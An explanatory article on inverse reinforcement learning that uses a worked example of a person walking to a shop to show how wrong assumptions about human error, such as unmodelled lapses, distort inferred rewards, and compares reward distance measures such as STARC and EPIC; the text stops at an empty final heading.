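# How wrong assumptions about human error affect the rewards inferred by inverse reinforcement learning

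## What does inverse reinforcement learning assume about human error?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers what someone is trying to achieve from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores each thing that can happen, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour with the highest total score. This works for chess, where a win can score 1 and a loss −1, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write the score down. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. An IRL algorithm starts from recorded behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, the data were 110 million Google Maps trips, and the inferred reward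 described how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery.

*Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) assumes that the observed behaviour is optimal. But people forget things, take wrong turnings and put off work they care about. An IRL algorithm that learns from people therefore needs an assumption about how they err. Any assumption simple enough to compute with will be wrong in some cases, which can make the inferred reward wrong too. These errors matter most for a value learner, a system that infers what people want and acts on the result. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on the Alignment Forum, note that Stuart Russell in particular has proposed IRL as a way for AI systems to learn human values.

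### A walk to the shop

Suppose Ada sets out from home to buy milk. IRL researchers would describe her situation as a Markov decision process. The *states* are the places she can be (home, the park and the shop). The *actions* are what she can do in each state. At home she can take the road, which leads to the shop in one step, or go to the park. The park has a left path and a right path, and both lead to the shop in one more step. A *transition function* gives the probability that an action in one state leads to another state, and in this example each action has only one possible outcome. The *reward function* R assigns a number to each step, say 10 for reaching the shop and 0 for entering the park. The walk ends at the shop.

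The *discount rate* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward shrinks with each step of delay. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that comes one step later counts for 9. A *policy* π is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state, so "always the road" is a policy and "the road three days in four" is another. Finally, the *action value* Q\*(s, a) is the total discounted reward Ada can expect if she takes action a in state s and chooses perfectly ever after:

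$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

Taking the road has a value of 10, and going by the park has a value of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so a perfect chooser always takes the road.

Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from actions to rewards. A learner that sees Ada take the park route on most days can't tell from her movements alone whether she likes the park, doesn't know about the road, or is following a habit. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who walks to a café that has already closed. If the learner assumes that this person knew the opening hours, it has to explain the trip some other way, and may conclude that they wanted a walk rather than a drink.

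A learner can infer reward from behaviour only with an assumption about how a reward function produces behaviour. This assumption is the *human model*, which many papers call a behavioural model. The part of it that describes how choices scatter around the best one is the *noise model*.

### The three standard models

Most IRL algorithms use one of three human models, according to Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The oldest is *optimality*, under which a person only ever takes actions with the highest value:

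$$\pi(a \mid s) > 0 \;\text{ only if }\; a \in \arg\max_{a'} Q^*(s,a')$$

This leaves no room for error. Suppose the learner starts with the correct value of the shop to Ada, which is 10. If Ada uses both routes, the learner must infer that they are equal in value, so entering the park is worth exactly 1. It infers the same value whether she takes the park route every other day or once a year.

*Boltzmann rationality* turns the frequencies into evidence. Researchers usually trace its use in IRL to Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of β times its value:

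$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, Q^*(s,a)\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(\beta\, Q^*(s,a')\right)}$$

Every action has some chance of being chosen, and better actions have a higher chance. The *rationality parameter* β sets how reliably a person chooses the better action. (Some papers call β the temperature, which is confusing because a higher β means less noise.) The road is worth 1 more than the park, so the odds that Ada takes it are e^β to 1. At β = 0.1 she takes the road 52% of the time, nearly a coin toss. At β = 1 she takes it 73% of the time, and at β = 5 more than 99%. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same range in simulated grid worlds, where four settings of β produced behaviour from random movement to expert play.

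β enters the formula only as a multiplier of Q\*, and doubling every reward doubles every Q\*. Ada with β = 1 and a shop worth 10 therefore behaves exactly like Ada with β = 2 and a shop worth 5. Her walks cannot reveal whether she is keen and careless or lukewarm and careful.

The model assumes that how likely a mistake is, relative to the best action, depends only on how much worse it is than that action. If choosing the wrong route is as bad for Ada as choosing the wrong phone contract, she is equally prone to both mistakes. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes this as treating departures from the best choice as uniform random noise rather than bias in some direction. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) observes that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational agent would need an exact estimate of every action value, which is not what is usually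 meant by bounded rationality. Ada would have to work out the values 10 and 9 correctly, assuming she will make no mistakes later on, and then choose at random, with the better action more likely.

The *maximal causal entropy* model, which most papers credit to Brian Ziebart, removes that last oddity by building the randomness into the goal. The person maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness at each step:

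$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Big(R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) + \alpha H(\pi(s_t))\Big)\right]$$

H is the entropy of the choice, which is 0 for a certainty and ln 2, about 0.69, for a fair coin toss. The weight α sets the size of the bonus. "Causal" means that each action may depend on what has happened so far but not on what will happen later, as *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) explains. The best policy again has the exponential form, with 1/α in the place of β, but it uses a "soft" action value that counts future bonuses too:

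$$Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma\, \alpha \log \sum_{a'} \exp\left(Q_{\text{soft}}(s',a')/\alpha\right)\right]$$

The number of equally good paths through the park now matters, though it has no effect under Boltzmann rationality. With α = 1, being in the park is worth 10 + ln 2, or about 10.69, because Ada can choose between the two paths at random without losing any reward. Seen from home, the park route is worth 0.9 × 10.69 = 9.62, and the probability that she takes the road drops from 73% to 59%. As with β, only the size of the reward relative to the noise matters. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a wrong noise level in this model is equivalent to a rescaled reward.

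Skalse and Abate suggest that a person with limited abilities avoids plans that a single slip would ruin, and that the bonus for randomness roughly captures this. Economists reached the same formula from a different assumption. In the models that Rawat and Rust survey, people never err. They have private reasons that change from day to day, such as the sun being out or a shoe pinching, and their choices look random to an observer who cannot see those reasons. If the private reasons follow a particular distribution, the choice probabilities are identical to those of the entropy model. The two paths still raise the value of the park, but now because Ada can pick whichever suits her that day.

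The data don't show which of these explanations is true, but a value learner would need to know. Steering Ada to the road would help her if her days in the park are slips, but the learner should leave her alone if she has reasons for going that way.

### When the assumed model is not the true one

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the effect of a wrong human model with two functions. Let f be the map from reward to policy that the learner assumes, and g the map that actually produced the behaviour. The person's true reward is R, so the learner observes the policy g(R). It returns a reward R′ that would have produced this policy under its own assumption:

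$$f(R') = g(R)$$

If f and g are the same function, the human model is correct. Any difference between them is *misspecification*. Both functions include the discount rate and the transition function, so a learner that is wrong about how much Ada values future rewards, or about where her actions lead, has a misspecified model even if its noise formula is correct. The set-up is also idealised, because the learner sees the whole policy, as if it had unlimited data, and Skalse and Abate require that f can produce every policy that g can. When no reward fits exactly, a common fallback is to choose the reward that makes the data most probable.

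Suppose Ada's true reward is 10 for the shop and 0 for the park, and she takes the park route on 73% of days purely from habit. The learner knows the value of the shop and assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1. It can then explain the 73% only if the park route is worth 1 more than the road, or 11 in total. The shop accounts for 9 of that, so the learner infers a reward of 2 for entering the park. This inferred reward, R′, matches how often Ada chooses each route, so another thousand days of observation would only support it, even though her true reward for the park is 0.

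Whether the false reward does any harm depends on what it is used for. If the aim is to make a machine imitate the demonstrator, it does none, because a robot that follows the policy f(R′) walks exactly as Ada walks. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) proves a similar result for an algorithm that may never recover the expert's reward. The algorithm's policy still performs nearly as well as the expert's when measured by that reward.

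The other use is to find out what the person wants, which requires the correct reward. A value learner that plans Ada's route from the wrong reward will send her through the park every day, when she would be better off on the road. Economists also need to know what people want when they forecast something without precedent. Rawat and Rust cite a study of Danish car taxes, which had varied so little that past behaviour alone could not show the effect of a cut, so the researchers had to estimate what car buyers wanted and then simulate their choices under new taxes.

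### Many rewards can fit even a correct model

A second difficulty is that different rewards can explain the same behavior even when the learner's assumptions are true. Suppose Ada really is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 and takes the road 73% of the time, and the learner knows all this but not the value of the shop. The road must then be worth 1 more than the park. This would hold if the shop were worth 10 and the park 0, but also if the shop were worth 0 and the park −1, in which case Ada wants nothing from the shop and mildly dislikes the park. These two rewards differ by *potential shaping*, a shift of reward between earlier and later steps, and they rank every route through these streets identically. They lead to different choices if Ada can also stay at home for a reward of 0, because only the first gives her a reason to go out.

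Different rewards can explain the same behaviour, a problem researchers call partial identifiability. Ng and Russell treated it as a key issue, and it is severe under the optimality model. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that every policy is optimal for someone whose reward is zero everywhere, so no behaviour can rule that reward out. More data does not help. In *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Cao, Cohen and Szpruch gave a learner the exact policy and transition probabilities in a simulated problem. The reward it found reproduced the policy closely but was not the true reward.

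Misspecification can make the learner rule out the true reward, whereas ambiguity leaves it among the candidates. When Ada walked through the park from habit, her true reward predicted that she would take that route 27% of the time, but the learner observed her taking it 73% of the time and so rejected the true reward.

### How people depart from the standard models

Nobody in the field claims that the standard models are literally true. Skalse and Abate cite a long line of psychological research on two of the models' assumptions. The first is that people discount future rewards by the same factor at every step, whereas they tend to discount steeply over short delays and gently over long ones. The second is that people are indifferent to risk, although they often aren't.

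In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents to produce behaviour that a second program could not tell from a demonstrator's. For two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail with a simulated hand, they had demonstrations from both a human operator and a trained machine, and the design choices that worked best differed between the two. For instance, letting the second program see actions as well as positions usually helped with machine demonstrations and hurt with human ones. They concluded that artificial demonstrations are a poor substitute for human data.

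Skalse and Abate cite this result as showing that human data differ observably from data made with the standard assumptions. The result is somewhat weaker than that, because it covers only two tasks and the artificial demonstrations came from trained agents rather than being sampled from the Boltzmann formula. Some of the difference may also come from the set-up, since the human operator could stop when the task seemed done, while the imitating agent had to continue for exactly 200 steps.

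Orsini and colleagues note that human demonstrators sometimes sit idle, for example while they think about the next move. In such a state, idling has a very high probability and the useful action a low one. Under the Boltzmann noise model, the learner must infer that the most frequent action is the most valuable. If idling leaves the state unchanged, then idling forever is the best policy in that state under the inferred reward.

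## How does a wrong noise model distort the inferred reward?

A single choice, repeated many times, is enough to show how a false assumption about noise changes the inferred reward. Suppose the shop offers Ada a free bag of cherries every day. She can take it or leave it, and leaving it is worth 0 to her. If the bag is worth v and Ada is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, she takes it with probability

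$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-v}}$$

A learner that assumes this model and observes the rate p can solve for v:

$$v = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The inferred reward is the logarithm of the odds that she takes the bag. It is 0 if she takes the bag half the time and 4 if she takes it 98.2% of the time.

How much a mistake about p matters depends on the slope of this formula:

$$\frac{dv}{dp} = \frac{1}{p(1-p)}$$

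The slope of the inferred reward with respect to the choice rate is 4 at a rate of 50%, 11 at 90% and 101 at 99%. An error of a tenth of a percentage point in the rate therefore changes the inferred reward by 0.004 at 50% and by about 0.1 at 99%. The errors grow as choices become nearly certain, and a person cares most about those choices.

The errors also spread to choices that the learner has never seen. The Bradley–Terry model applies the same formula to a choice between any two options, with the difference in their rewards in place of v. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) imagines two such models trained on the same data. One predicts that people choose A over C 99.99% of the time, and the other 98.01%. Both predict that people choose C over B only 2% of the time. Asked about A against B, the first model predicts that A wins 99.5%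 of the time and the second that it is a coin toss. (The paper prints 0.96 for the first figure, but its formula gives 0.995.)

### A person who picks at random 2% of the time

Now suppose the shop offers a small bag on some days, worth 4 to Ada, and a large bag on others, worth 8. She is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, except that on 2% of days she is distracted and takes or leaves the bag at random. She takes the bag on half of her distracted days anyway, so the true rate is

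$$p = 0.98 \cdot \frac{1}{1+e^{-v}} + 0.01$$

The learner doesn't know about the distracted days and applies the log-odds formula as before.

| True value | Rate if never distracted | Actual rate | Inferred value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 72.6% | 0.98 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 87.3% | 1.93 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 97.2% | 3.56 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 98.97% | 4.56 |
| 12 | 99.999% | 99.0% | 4.59 |

The distraction changes the rate by at most one percentage point. This has little effect on the inferred value when Ada's preference is weak, but it keeps that value from exceeding ln 99, or about 4.60, however much she likes cherries.

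The learner still ranks the large bag above the small one, so it gives Ada the large bag if she can have either. But it can choose wrongly when there is a risk. Suppose it can get her either the small bag for certain or a ticket with a 60% chance of the large bag and nothing otherwise. By Ada's true values, the ticket is worth 0.6 × 8 = 4.8, more than the small bag's 4. By the inferred values, the ticket is worth 0.6 × 4.56 = 2.74, less than the small bag's 3.56, so the learner takes the small bag. Ada would want the ticket at any chance above 50%, but the learner would choose it only above 78%.

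This kind of damage can be estimated roughly by multiplying the error in the rate by the slope. Skoog and Kiefer (1984), in *Local Asymptotic Specification Error Analysis*, derived an approximation for the bias that a slightly wrong model causes, with models of discrete choice among their examples. The multiplication works tolerably for the small bag, where it predicts that the inferred value will be 0.55 too low and the true shortfall is 0.44. It fails for the large bag, where it predicts a shortfall of 30 and the true one is 3.4. An undistracted Ada refuses the large bag only 0.03% of the time, so adding just 1% to the refusal rate makes refusals about thirty times as frequent.

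A figure of 2% is realistic. Psychologists who measure perception call such moments of inattention *lapses* and have long had to deal with the same ceiling. *Psychophysical measurements in children* explains that a 5% lapse rate limits a person to 97.5% correct answers, even on easy questions. *Enhancing simulations with intra-subject variability for improved psychophysical assessments* reports a proposed range of 0 to 6% for lapse rates fitted to data, but allowed up to 10% because older people and neurological patients may be less attentive.

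Some reward learners do allow for lapses. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), which trained agents from people's comparisons of short video clips, assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because human raters keep making some mistakes even when one clip is far better. This assumption would work badly for Ada. It implies that she refuses any bag at least 5% of the time, but she refuses the small one on only 2.8% of days. No finite reward can produce a rate that low, so the fitted values of both the small and large bags rise without limit. Assuming too many lapses can therefore make the inferred reward less accurate than assuming none.

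Whether a correction is worth making also depends on how certain the choices are. *The Effect of Misclassifications in Probit Models* (Hug, 2010) simulated yes-or-no data in which a known share of the answers was wrong, then compared an ordinary model with one that estimates that share. The corrected model was generally better only when at least 5% of the answers were wrong. At 2%, the extra uncertainty from estimating one more number tended to cancel the benefit. This fits the slope formula, because Hug's settings put most of the true probabilities between about 6% and 68%, where a small error in the assumed share of wrong answers does little harm. The result therefore doesn't show that such an error is harmless for choices that people make 99% of the time.

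### What happens with unlimited data

Watching Ada for longer doesn't correct the inferred value of the large bag, which converges to 4.56 while the true value is 8. The typical sampling error is about 0.31 after 1,000 offers of the bag and about 0.03 after 100,000.

Many popular IRL algorithms use maximum likelihood estimation, which chooses the parameter values that make the data most probable. They use it because it handles large problems better than Bayesian methods do, as Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) note in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, the econometrician Halbert White (1982) showed that when the assumed model is false, the estimate still converges to a definite limit, but this limit may differ from the true value of what the researcher wanted to know.

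The limit is the set of parameters whose predictions have the smallest KL divergence from the actual behaviour. KL divergence measures how badly one probability distribution predicts data drawn from another. For a yes-or-no choice that a person makes at rate q, and that the model predicts at rate p, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

It is 0 if p = q and positive otherwise. Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016), a set of lecture notes, gives a short derivation. Write g for the true distribution of the data and f(x | θ) for the model's distribution with parameters θ. As the data accumulate, the average log-probability that the model gives them approaches

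$$\mathbb{E}_g[\log f(X \mid \theta)] = \mathbb{E}_g[\log g(X)] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(g \,\|\, f(\cdot \mid \theta)\big)$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on θ, so maximizing the probability of the data is the same as minimizing the KL divergence.

In Ada's case the divergence reaches 0, because the learner can match any refusal rate by adjusting the value of the bag. The true value of 8 fits badly because, under the learner's assumptions, Ada would refuse about once in 3,000 offers, but she refuses about once in 97. After 1,000 offers, the data will typically be around 100 billion times as probable under a value of 4.56 as under the true value.

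The learner can no longer fit the data perfectly once it sees more kinds of choice than it has rewards to adjust. Suppose that on some days the shop offers Ada the small bag or the large bag. The large one is worth 4 more, so she picks it 97.2% of the time, at odds of about 35 to 1. She takes the small bag over nothing at the same odds. Under the Boltzmann model, her odds of taking the large bag over nothing should be the product of these two odds, about 1,240 to 1. With her lapses, the actual odds are 96 to 1. No pair of values for the two bags can reproduce all three rates, so the maximum-likelihood values are a compromise among them.

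Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, worked out which rewards the Bradley–Terry model recovers when no single set of rewards fits every pair of options. The fit minimises the average KL divergence between the actual and predicted choice rates, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. These weights help determine the inferred rewards when the model is false. They make no difference in the long run if the model is correct and every pair appears, because one set of rewards then fits all the pairs.

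If the three kinds of choice are equally common, the learner infers 3.27 for the small bag and 6.55 for the large one. Both values are too low, but their ratio is right, so the learner correctly takes the ticket with a 60% chance of the large bag. If Ada chooses between the two bags only a twentieth as often as she makes each of the other two kinds of choice, the learner infers 3.38 and 5.27. The ticket is then worth 0.6 × 5.27 = 3.16, and the learner turns it down. Ada's values and lapses are the same in both cases, and the learner has unlimited data in both, so its decision changes only because the shop offers a different mix of choices.

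The compromise can even reverse the average preference in the data. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), a paper on language models trained from people's comparisons of their answers, constructs a case with four possible answers in two groups. The average log-odds favour the first group, but the best Bradley–Terry fit gives the second group the higher average reward. The case is rather artificial because its preferences are circular, with people choosing b over d 98% of the time, d over c 94% and c over b 64%. No reward function could produce these preferences, so there is no true ranking to compare the fit against.

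### Scale, intervals and order

The harm done by a wrong noise model depends on whether it changes the scale of the inferred rewards, the intervals between them, or their order.

A wrong β changes only the scale of the inferred reward. If Ada's β is really 0.5 and she has no lapses, a learner that assumes 1 infers values of 2 and 4 instead of 4 and 8. It still makes the right choice between any two gambles over cherries. But it can make mistakes when it compares the inferred reward with a number from another source. If a programmer has given a delivery robot a penalty of 3 per trip on Ada's true scale, the robot won't fetch a small bag, because it infers a value of 2 when the true value is 4.

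A similar problem arises with language models, which developers usually train to earn a high inferred reward while staying close to an earlier version of the model. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, points out that the scale of the reward matters if the penalty for moving away has a fixed weight, because larger rewards then justify moving further. If the developer sets a limit on the distance instead, doubling every reward does not change the result of training.

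Interval errors are harder to avoid. They come from the shape of the curve that links reward to choice, which Kallus and others call the link function. Ada's lapses flatten the top of this curve, so the learner squeezes large values together. With other kinds of noise, it can stretch them apart. Suppose Ada has no lapses, but her noise follows a bell curve, adjusted to match the Boltzmann curve for nearly even choices. Large mistakes are much rarer under a bell curve, and the learner takes her extra consistency as a sign of stronger preferences. It infers about 5.1 for the small bag and 15.1 for the large one. It would give up the small bag for a 40% chance of the large one, which is a bad trade by her true values (an expected 3.2 against 4). In practice, it would need several million offers to see her refuse the large bag once, and until then maximum likelihood would put no upper limit on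 that bag's value.

A Boltzmann learner also stretches the intervals between rewards when the true probability of choosing an option rises linearly with its reward. If, against an alternative worth 0, an option worth 4 is chosen 70% of the time and one worth 8 is chosen 90% of the time, the learner infers rewards of 0.85 and 2.20, a ratio of 2.6 instead of 2. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) tested this mismatch in two simulated environments, where the true link was linear but most of the learning methods assumed the Boltzmann curve. Most of those methods performed significantly worse than they had without the mismatch. The paper's own method did about as well as before, because it estimates only the sign of each preference and so doesn't need a particular curve.

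Choices against a single baseline can't determine the intervals alone. If the learner knows only that Ada takes better bags more often, it can infer from her rates that she prefers the large bag, but any estimate of how much comes from the assumed curve. Direct choices between the bags add information, because the interval from nothing to the small bag and the interval from small to large must add up to the interval from nothing to large. Kallus proves that with three or more options and a rich enough set of comparisons, this requirement determines the intervals up to a change of scale, even if the curve is unknown, provided that the same curve applies to every comparison.

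If the same curve applies to every choice, the learner ranks the bags correctly in Ada's original situation, where she always chooses between a bag and nothing. She takes more valuable bags more often, and the learner assigns higher values to bags she takes more often. The ranking can reverse when her errors depend on what is on offer. Suppose the shop offers small bags on quiet mornings, when Ada is never distracted, and large bags on busy afternoons, when she picks at random 4% of the time. The learner correctly infers a value of 4 for the small bag but infers 3.88 for the large one, so it concludes that she prefers fewer cherries. A β that varies between situations can have the same effect.

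Economists have studied this distinction between errors that depend on the circumstances and errors that don't in survey answers. Meyer and Mittag (2017), in *Misclassification in binary choice models*, found that wrong answers usually shrink the estimated effects, much as Ada's lapses shrink her inferred values. They also found that wrongly restricting how the errors relate to the circumstances made the bias worse for every estimator they examined.

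The inferred order of the rewards is more likely to be wrong when the errors all push in one direction. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a simulated person in a grid world with one reward at the top and another at the bottom. The person looks at most four steps ahead, sees only the bottom reward and walks to it. A Boltzmann-rational person would take that path only if the bottom reward were not much smaller than the top one. If the top reward is much larger, a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality will reject the true rewards and may conclude that the person prefers the bottom one.

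## When are two reward functions close enough?

Ada's lapses lowered the inferred value of a large bag of cherries from 8 to 4.56. Whether that is a large error depends on how we measure the difference between two reward functions, and IRL researchers use several measures. Hong and colleagues measure the plain distance between the true and inferred reward parameters. Skalse and Abate at first asked only whether the two rewards rank policies in the same way. A year later, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) replaced that yes-or-no test with a graded distance. A theorem that small errors in the human model cause only small errors in the inferred reward can hold under one measure and fail under another.

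The measures can conflict even on a single choice. Suppose the shop offers Ada cherries, plums or turnips, worth 3, 2 and 0 to her, and a learner infers 3, 0 and 2. The learner correctly ranks cherries first, so it gives her cherries every day. When the cherries sell out, it gives her turnips instead of plums. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) uses the same pattern to criticise the usual test of a learned reward, which is to train a policy on it and see how the policy behaves. A reward with this flaw passes the test as long as the best option is available. The test can also reject a good reward if the training goes badly.

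### Changes that leave the policy ordering alone

The *policy ordering* is the ranking of all policies by the expected total reward they earn. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or *positive scaling*, doesn't affect it. Neither does *potential shaping*, which gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and changes the rewards to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

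Along any route, each state's potential is added to the total when Ada arrives and subtracted, with the same discount, when she moves on. These terms cancel, leaving only the starting state's potential, which is the same for every route. Earlier, a shop worth 10 and a park worth 0 explained Ada's walks just as well as a shop worth 0 and a park worth −1. A potential of 10 at home and in the park, and 0 at the shop, turns the first reward into the second. It lowers the total for both routes by 10, from 10 to 0 for the road and from 9 to −1 for the park route.

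*Next-state redistribution* changes the rewards for the possible outcomes of an action while keeping their average the same. Say the shop also sells a surprise bag, which contains cherries half the time and plums the other half. It is worth 2.5 to Ada on average. The average would also be 2.5 if the bag's cherries were worth 1 and its plums 4. Ada can choose the bag but not its contents, so every policy's expected reward stays the same. Outcomes with a probability of zero can have any reward.

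Skalse and Abate proved that, in an environment with finitely many states and actions, two reward functions rank policies in the same order if and only if some combination of potential shaping, next-state redistribution and positive scaling turns one into the other.

A weaker standard requires only that the two rewards have the same optimal policies. The learner that infers (3, 0, 2) meets it, because cherries have the highest reward under both, but gets the policy ordering wrong. Matching the policy ordering also takes more than ranking the foods correctly, because policies include mixtures. The learner that ignored Ada's lapses ranked the two cherry bags correctly but turned down a gamble on the large bag that she would have taken. Almost any error in the intervals between rewards therefore changes the policy ordering, and a yes-or-no test doesn't distinguish a slight error from a disastrous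 one.

### Why plain distance and test accuracy mislead

Euclidean distance gives a graded measure of how far apart two reward functions are, but it doesn't reliably reflect how differently they rank policies. If R is Ada's true values (3, 2, 0), then R and 100R are 357 apart, although they rank all policies identically. By contrast, the rewards 0.01R and −0.01R are only 0.07 apart, although they rank policies in opposite orders. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) reject Euclidean distance for this reason in *STARC*.

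They also object to judging a learned reward by its accuracy on test data. Planning searches for the policy with the highest inferred reward, so it tends to find whatever the learner has overrated, even if that was rare in the data. Suppose one walk in a thousand goes along a canal path that is worth 0 to Ada. The learner rates this path at 11 and is right about everything else, so its average error over the recorded walks is only 0.011. But the road is worth 10, so the learner sends her along the canal every day, and she loses 10 each time.

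### STARC step by step

Skalse and colleagues designed STARC, short for "standardised reward comparison", to ignore exactly the changes that preserve the policy ordering. It is a family of distances. Skalse and Abate use the following version in their theorems:

1. Consider every reward function that potential shaping and next-state redistribution can produce from R, and take the one with the smallest length (the square root of the sum of squares). For a single choice, this means subtracting the mean. (3, 2, 0) becomes (1.33, 0.33, −1.67), and (3, 0, 2) becomes (1.33, −1.67, 0.33).
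2. Divide by the length, which removes the scale. Both lengths are 2.16, so the results are (0.62, 0.15, −0.77) and (0.62, −0.77, 0.15).
3. Halve the plain distance between the results. It is 1.31 here, so the STARC distance is about 0.65.

If c(R) is the result of the first step, the formula is

$$d(R_1,R_2) = \frac{1}{2}\left\| \frac{c(R_1)}{\|c(R_1)\|} - \frac{c(R_2)}{\|c(R_2)\|} \right\|$$

The distance is 0 if the two rewards rank policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in the opposite order. In between, it is the sine of half the angle between the two standardised rewards. Skalse and Abate describe rewards at right angles as about 0.5 apart, but their formula gives 0.71 for right angles and 0.5 for an angle of 60 degrees.

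The errors in the value of Ada's cherry bags look modest on this scale. If the options are nothing, the small bag and the large bag, a wrong β gives a distance of 0, the bell-curve noise gives 0.09 and the 2% lapses give 0.16. The lapses that occurred only on busy afternoons give 0.27. They reversed the order of the two bags, but the distance is still well below 0.65 because the inferred rewards put both bags far above nothing.

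### What the distance guarantees

*Regret* is the true reward lost by acting on the inferred reward. The learner that infers (3, 0, 2) has no regret while there are cherries, yet its STARC distance is large. This is because STARC tracks a harsher kind of regret: the most Ada could lose if the learner replaced any policy with any other that it ranks at least as high. Let J₁(π) be the expected total reward of a policy under the true reward, and J₂(π) the same under the inferred one. Skalse and colleagues prove that whenever J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁),

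$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U \cdot \left(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\right)\cdot d(R_1,R_2)$$

The bracket is the difference between the best and worst that any policy can achieve. They also prove that some such replacement always loses at least L times the same product. U and L are positive constants that depend on the environment but not on the two rewards. Every replacement is therefore nearly harmless when the distance is small, but at least one is harmful when the distance is large.

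In the food example, the worst replacement starts from a policy of eating cherries two days in three and plums on the third. Under the learned reward, this policy is worth 2 a day, the same as eating turnips every day, so the learner may switch to turnips. Under Ada's true reward, the switch lowers the value from 2.67 a day to 0, a loss of 89% of the 3-a-day difference between her best and worst policies.

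| Measure | R and 100R | 0.01R and −0.01R | (3, 2, 0) and (3, 0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain distance | 357 | 0.07 | 2.83 |
| Same optimal policies? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Same policy ordering? | Yes | No | No |
| STARC distance | 0 | 1 | 0.65 |
| Regret of the learner's favourite option | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Regret of the worst replacement | 0% | 100% | 89% |

Any other distance that gives both upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret must agree with STARC up to constant factors. Skalse and colleagues call their definition of regret fairly strong, and a learner that only carries out the policy it ranks highest may do much better than the worst case. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that U, the constant in the upper bound, is small, so a distance of 0.1 doesn't mean that at most 10% of the reward is at risk.

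### The objection to EPIC

Gleave and colleagues introduced STARC's best-known predecessor, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). EPIC also removes potential shaping, then computes the correlation ρ between the two rewards over a chosen set of steps. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is again 0.65 for the three foods when they are weighted equally.

The two measures come apart when some steps are impossible. EPIC ignores the transition function and can include impossible steps on purpose, because they may become possible somewhere else. In return, its guarantee isn't limited to one set of transition probabilities. If π_A and π_B are the best policies for rewards R_A and R_B, the regret under R_A of following π_B is at most

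$$\frac{16K}{1-\gamma}\,\|R_A\|_2\, D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B)$$

K is small if the chosen steps resemble those that the two policies actually take.

Skalse and colleagues object that this bound compares the loss with the size of the reward function instead of with how much reward the policies can gain or lose. Suppose both rewards value mangoes, which the shop never stocks, at 1,000 and are opposite on the other three foods, (3, 2, 0) and (−3, −2, 0). The correlation over all four foods is almost perfect and gives a distance of 0.0025, but the learner would serve Ada turnips, the stocked food she likes least. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) makes a similar point about learned rewards, which are often arbitrary for steps that can't occur.

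Skalse and colleagues also show that EPIC has no lower bound, since it can assign a positive distance to rewards that rank policies identically in every environment. Gleave and colleagues had already conceded this and pointed out that no distance could have a lower bound in all environments. For example, if the next state is random whatever the agent does, every policy earns the same and regret is always zero. STARC gets its lower bound by fixing the environment. The objection to EPIC is therefore convincing if we only need to know whether a reward is safe to use in this shop. But if the shop might start selling mangoes, the tiny EPIC distance is informative, because mangoes would then be the best choice under both rewards.

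Skalse and colleagues compared the measures on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation with the regret of optimal policies was 0.856 for a STARC distance and 0.778 for EPIC. Estimates were much less reliable for a simulated robot arm with continuous movement. The estimated distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2, although the true distance was 0. Both measures also require the true reward, which researchers know in a theorem or a benchmark but rarely know for a real person.

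### Why a good reward can fail somewhere else

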